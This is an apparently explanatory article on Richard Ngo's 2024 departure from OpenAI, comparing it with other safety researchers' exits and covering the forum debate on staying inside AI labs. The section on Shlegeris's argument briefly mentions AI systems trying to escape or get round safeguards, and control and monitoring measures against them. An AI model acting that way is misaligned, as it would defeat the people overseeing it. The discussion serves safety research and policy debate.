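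In her message, quoted by Futurism, she also wrote that she was "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last ~year" and by the loss of many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture. She did not specify the shifts. Futurism guessed at a link to Altman's dismissal because the period reached back that far. Her message was still affectionate, thanking OpenAI for supporting "slightly weird" policy research and reminding her colleagues that their mission was more than building AGI. She planned to take a break, write and talk to people before choosing another job.

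Campbell gave more detail in May 2026, when she testified for Musk that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to Piedmont Exedra. She had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The company had given her the chance to find another post, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. When OpenAI's lawyers suggested that the mission required enormous computing power, she agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Musk's lawyers called her to help their case, but her account agrees with what she wrote in 2024, before she had any role in the trial.

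### Departures with other explanations

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in the spring of 2024, officially for leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything confidential. In his account, which Mowshowitz summarised, he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he received a formal warning for sending it to the board after a serious security incident. He says that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. Mowshowitz stressed that this is one side of a dispute. If this account is accurate, Aschenbrenner lost his job for raising the kind of specific objection that Ngo did not mention in his note.

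Lilian Weng, the vice-president of research and safety, announced her resignation the week before Ngo did and said she was ready for something new. She later joined Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's startup. She gave no evidence that she left in protest, and may have changed jobs for ordinary reasons.

Steven Adler left late in 2024 after four years but did not explain why until 27 January 2025. He said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He criticised the whole industry, arguing that even a company that wanted to act responsibly would come under pressure to speed up if its rivals cut corners.

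### How Ngo's explanation compares

| Person and role | Left in 2024 | Main stated reasons | Tone towards OpenAI | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April | Lost trust that its leaders would handle AGI responsibly | Critical of leaders, warm to colleagues | Open letter, then AI Futures Project |
| Leike, co-head of Superalignment | May | Too little computing power; products ahead of safety | Openly critical, with praise for staff | Anthropic |
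| Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | October | Limits on publishing; independence | Friendly; recommended working there | Nonprofit policy work |
| Ngo, governance researcher | November | Unanswered questions; difficulty of making AGI go well | Warm but guarded | Independent research |
| Campbell, policy researcher | Around the end of November | End of her team; unsettling changes | Affectionate and worried | A break before choosing a new role |

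OpenAI could have met some of these complaints without changing its leaders. More computing power would have resolved much of Leike's complaint, and looser publishing rules would have resolved part of Brundage's. Campbell might have stayed if OpenAI had found another place in the company for readiness research. Kokotajlo's distrust was harder to remedy, because he had already heard Altman agree with him and seen little change.

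Ngo's reasons seem closest to Kokotajlo's, since both wrote about trust. But Kokotajlo distrusted OpenAI's leaders, while Ngo doubted in his note that his own work there would do good. The forum comment that is probably Ngo's also calls the leadership untrustworthy, which brings their views much closer. They still differed about what to do, since Kokotajlo wanted OpenAI to invest more in safety research and Ngo was unsure which contributions would help.

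Ngo's tone was closer to Brundage's. Both looked back fondly and described leaving partly as a chance to work more freely. Both left after OpenAI had promised to drop its ban on criticism, so the exit contract is less likely to explain their politeness than it is to explain Sutskever's. Unlike Brundage, Ngo did not encourage people to join the company, and his closing appeal for integrity sounds more like a warning than Brundage's advice does.

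Judged only by wording, Campbell's message is the closest to Ngo's. Both mentioned Brundage's departure, referred to troubling but unspecified events of the past year, and distinguished building AGI from making sure it does good. Campbell later gave some of the missing details in her testimony, but these don't establish what Ngo meant, since he may have had other events in mind.

The differences in tone mattered less by April 2025, when Ngo, Kokotajlo, Campbell and Adler all signed the brief against OpenAI's restructuring. Two of the signatories had left with affectionate notes. Neither Brundage nor Leike, who had written the angriest farewell of the group, appears in the list of signatories that Goldman published.

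## How the resignation was reported and debated

### Press coverage

The specialist press treated Ngo's exit as the latest in a series of departures. Transformer called it "particularly symbolic" because he was vocal and influential among safety researchers and had worked on the subject since 2018, long before most people in AI took an interest in it. That judgement was based on his reputation, not his reasons for leaving, so readers can infer little from it about what he thought OpenAI had done wrong.

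Transformer's subheading quoted Ngo as finding it harder to trust that his work "would benefit the world", leaving out the last word of his sentence, "long-term". The article gave the full sentence. It also described the letter as "not entirely negative" and said that Ngo had other reasons for leaving besides his concerns.

DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication for the data centre industry, described Ngo as the latest employee to leave OpenAI. It first quoted his denial that his departure had a single main driver, then his unanswered questions and his doubts about contributing to the mission. The article also recounted Altman's dismissal and OpenAI's turn towards profit, which Ngo had not mentioned, though both fit his reference to the past twelve months.

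Transformer and DatacenterDynamics gave different impressions of OpenAI. Transformer wrote that even people who did not work mainly on safety were "abandoning ship", and named Murati, McGrew, Schulman and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research. DatacenterDynamics listed the same people but added that OpenAI's total staff had grown dramatically. Neither impression was wrong, because OpenAI was hiring quickly while losing many of the people who worried most about AGI.

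Neither outlet included comments by Ngo's colleagues or by people who replied to his post on X about his exit from OpenAI, so the early coverage consisted almost entirely of his own words and a list of earlier departures.

Mowshowitz printed the whole note in a newsletter issue mainly about whether AI progress was about to speed up or hit a wall. Some of his readers asked whether resigning was too mild a response for someone who feared a catastrophe, and others answered that no single insider could stop the development of AGI. Those who asked the question assumed more than Ngo had written. He had told his colleagues that it was hard to help prevent existential risks, but had not accused OpenAI of being about to cause one.

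### Whether Ngo left over safety policies

Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* debated Ngo's motives more carefully in January 2025. One reader asked whether the post implied that fewer safety staff should resign from leading laboratories in protest at poor safety policies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, replied that hardly anybody had resigned for that reason. He could think of perhaps one or two people who had, and he thought none of them had seen staying as a realistic option.

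Another commenter disagreed, counting around six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk quite strongly, by normal professional standards, as they left. The commenter named Kokotajlo, Adler, Brundage and Ngo among those who had left with a prominent public message, and someone else added Campbell. The commenter accepted that it was hard to say these people had quit to protest, but thought they had "definitely used their leaving to protest".

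Hatfield-Dodds answered that neither Brundage nor Ngo had given safety policies as a reason for leaving. He thought people had left because they expected to be more effective elsewhere, sometimes because they no longer trusted the lab to behave responsibly. The other commenter had "a very different read" of Ngo's message. The commenter agreed with Hatfield-Dodds about Brundage's resignation statement but pointed to harsh things Brundage had since written about OpenAI, while admitting that this involved "some tea-leaf reading".

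Hatfield-Dodds was right about the text, since Ngo's note does not mention any safety policy and Ngo had asked people to take it literally. Hatfield-Dodds works for a competitor of OpenAI, but that is little reason to discount his reading, which was less damaging to OpenAI than the alternative. The other commenter could still be right that the note was a protest of some kind, because a person can object to a company's behavior without naming a policy.

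A comment probably written by Ngo then distinguished distrust of the leadership from disagreement over safety policies. A participant replied that they had meant "safety policies" in the broader sense, and that they and Hatfield-Dodds might have been talking past each other. The exchange settled much of the dispute about wording but left open how much criticism to read into Ngo's friendly farewell.

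In May 2024, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good they can, had also debated how much to infer from a resignation message. In the thread *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, one warned that such messages "might not be very informative", because people who part ways have reasons to be nice about each other. Another replied that Sutskever could have chosen different nice things to say, or left out his confidence that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

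The reply also helps interpret Ngo's note. Courtesy may explain his praise for his colleagues, but he could have been polite without telling them that he had unanswered questions and found it harder to trust the value of his work. Those two statements are therefore the parts of the note most likely to show what he thought.

### The case for staying

The post that started this argument made a case for having worried people inside AI companies. In it, Shlegeris imagined a company in a rush that "pays lip service" to AI risk but does not take seriously the possibility that its own systems will work against it, though ten of its employees do. He thought those ten could substantially reduce the danger if they were thoughtful, and that ten such people were "much better than zero".

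They could gather concrete evidence of danger, which might persuade others to act. They could introduce measures that make it harder for an AI system to escape or cause other serious harm. They could also do alignment research to produce a model that people would be as comfortable as possible relying on.

Shlegeris did not expect the company to help much. The ten employees in his scenario have little political capital and must be easier for the company to tolerate than to fire. Their measures must take few resources and not get in anyone's way. He therefore wanted researchers outside the company to develop methods that the insiders could use. This is close to the work of his own organisation, Redwood Research, which studies "control", meaning ways to limit the damage an AI system can do even if it is trying to get round its safeguards.

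A reply, probably also by Shlegeris, applied the argument to resignations. The writer had talked to many people who had left leading AI companies because they thought the companies were not cautious enough. Most had found working there very unpleasant and believed their research would go better elsewhere. The writer usually advised such people to stay if the company had very few safety staff, depending on the person's skills. The writer made an exception for Anthropic, believing that enough people there would already try to introduce reasonable measures that one more would make less difference.

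Hatfield-Dodds thought Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of such a group. Much of the disagreement was about computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3% of the company's total. A commenter who had argued for that figure said that ten people among about a thousand researchers might expect 1%, but that they could get more because some of their requests, such as monitoring how the company used its own models, would seem reasonable to everybody.

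A commenter called Rohin, evidently the Google DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, started from the same 1% but instead lowered it to about 0.3%, because safety work needs less computing power than building more capable models and is worth less to a company that doesn't care about it. He still thought ten people could do useful work with that much.

The history of the Superalignment team supports the lower estimates. One commenter said that 3% was probably more than the team had ever received from OpenAI, which is true if the later estimate of 1–2% is correct. Ten employees with no public promise and no co-founder to argue for them were unlikely to receive more than that team did.

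Shah's main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without changing anyone else's work. He argued that production systems are complicated and that even finding out what another team is doing means bothering someone. One likely exception, he said, was checking records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, since nobody would have to wait for approval. He also doubted that ten random safety researchers would achieve much. The commenter who had defended the 3% agreed that some of them would need more "hustle and political savvy" than is typical in the field.

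Another reader suggested that the ten could blow the whistle or leak evidence anonymously. This may be the most valuable thing an insider can do, since outsiders cannot report evidence they never see. But the company could forbid the research that would produce the evidence, or refuse to let anyone publish it. One commenter feared that the company would come to see people worried about misaligned AI as troublesome and stop hiring them. If Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal is accurate, an insider can lose their job for raising concerns even within the company.

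Much of Shlegeris's argument applies poorly to Ngo. Shlegeris was thinking of people who could build and run safeguards, whereas Ngo wrote forecasts and thought about governance. Ngo's advantage was his access to Altman, which most safety engineers lack, but it was useful only if Altman acted on what he heard, and Kokotajlo's experience gave reason to doubt that he would. If Ngo had also come to distrust the leadership by November 2024, he had less reason to stay than an engineer who could improve the company's monitoring whether or not its chief executive was candid.

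### The case for leaving

People who leave can publish what they like and are more independent of the company's interests. Brundage gave both as reasons for leaving. They may also judge the company more clearly. Shlegeris's ten employees would have to "tread lightly" every day to keep their jobs, and might eventually struggle to tell a sufficient measure from one that merely avoids annoying anyone. Ngo later recalled something similar among OpenAI colleagues who advised caution.

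People still have incentives after they leave a company, though. Independent researchers need money and readers, and someone who resigned over a company's conduct has a reason to keep thinking badly of it. People who leave also lose access to much of the information they would need to check whether they were right.

Employees can lend a company credibility by working there. If Ngo's standing made his exit symbolic, as Transformer thought, his presence had presumably also helped OpenAI's reputation. In Shlegeris's scenario, ten sincere employees would make the company's lip service easier to believe. They could withdraw that support by resigning, but a quiet exit hurts a company less than an angry one, and according to the reply about departing staff, most of them had not directly criticised their former employers.

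One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* treated the resignations themselves as evidence. People who quit knew more about their companies than outsiders did, and presumably knew that safety staff could in principle make models safer. If they left anyway, they may have concluded that it would not work in practice. The commenter also cautioned, without accusing anyone in particular, that some people who quit over poor performance might say they quit over safety because it sounds better. The evidence is also lopsided, because people who find that they can make a difference tend to stay and have less reason to explain themselves in public.

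The effect on competition between companies is harder to judge. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Sutskever's exit, one reader warned against sending talented people to Anthropic to help it win the race to AGI, because similar reasoning had led to OpenAI's creation and, in this reader's view, to its cutting corners. Another thought a leading company might cut fewer corners, because it has less need to than one trying to catch up. Ngo's later remarks about careful companies that also move faster are closer to the first reader's view. That view counts against joining any leading laboratory, including those that employ the most safety researchers.

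### Ngo's work after OpenAI

Ngo's work since 2024 gives some evidence of what leaving allowed him to do, although nobody can know what he would have achieved by staying. He became an independent researcher and turned to basic questions about what an agent is. He thinks the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so a person, a company or an AI system might each be an agent made up of smaller agents with their own goals. If so, alignment researchers could learn something from economics and politics about how an AI system holds together or comes into conflict with itself. This work is very different from the forecasting he did at OpenAI, and it may take years to find out whether it helps.

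Ngo's *The Gentle Romance*, published in December 2025, contains 22 science fiction stories about the psychological and social effects of advanced AI, according to the podcast *Manifold*.

In 2026 Ngo agreed to give up his independence and join Resolution, an alignment organisation whose founders came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. Resolution hopes to use mathematical theory to guide automated alignment research, and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its initial funding includes a base sum of $108 million, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

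By Ngo's account, Resolution withdrew the offer because it feared that his public political statements would make it harder to hire other researchers. Ngo also reported that Geoffrey Irving, one of Resolution's founders, said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing statements. Some LessWrong readers called the decision a failure of open inquiry, while others thought Resolution was right to worry about its other hires.

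Ngo called it "a significant mistake" not to have thought harder, before accepting, about how joining Resolution might be bad, given the poor record of large organisations devoted to alignment. He was particularly worried that automating alignment research would also speed up progress in AI capabilities. He had shared a document about this with Resolution during the interviews, but had not pressed its leaders on how they would avoid it.

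He drew this lesson after losing the job, so disappointment may have influenced it. But he was criticising himself as well as Resolution. He described letting go of a serious doubt about an organisation he was keen to join, a mistake that people who argue for leaving laboratories often warn about. He also acknowledged that speaking freely is riskier for researchers who are younger and have less money.
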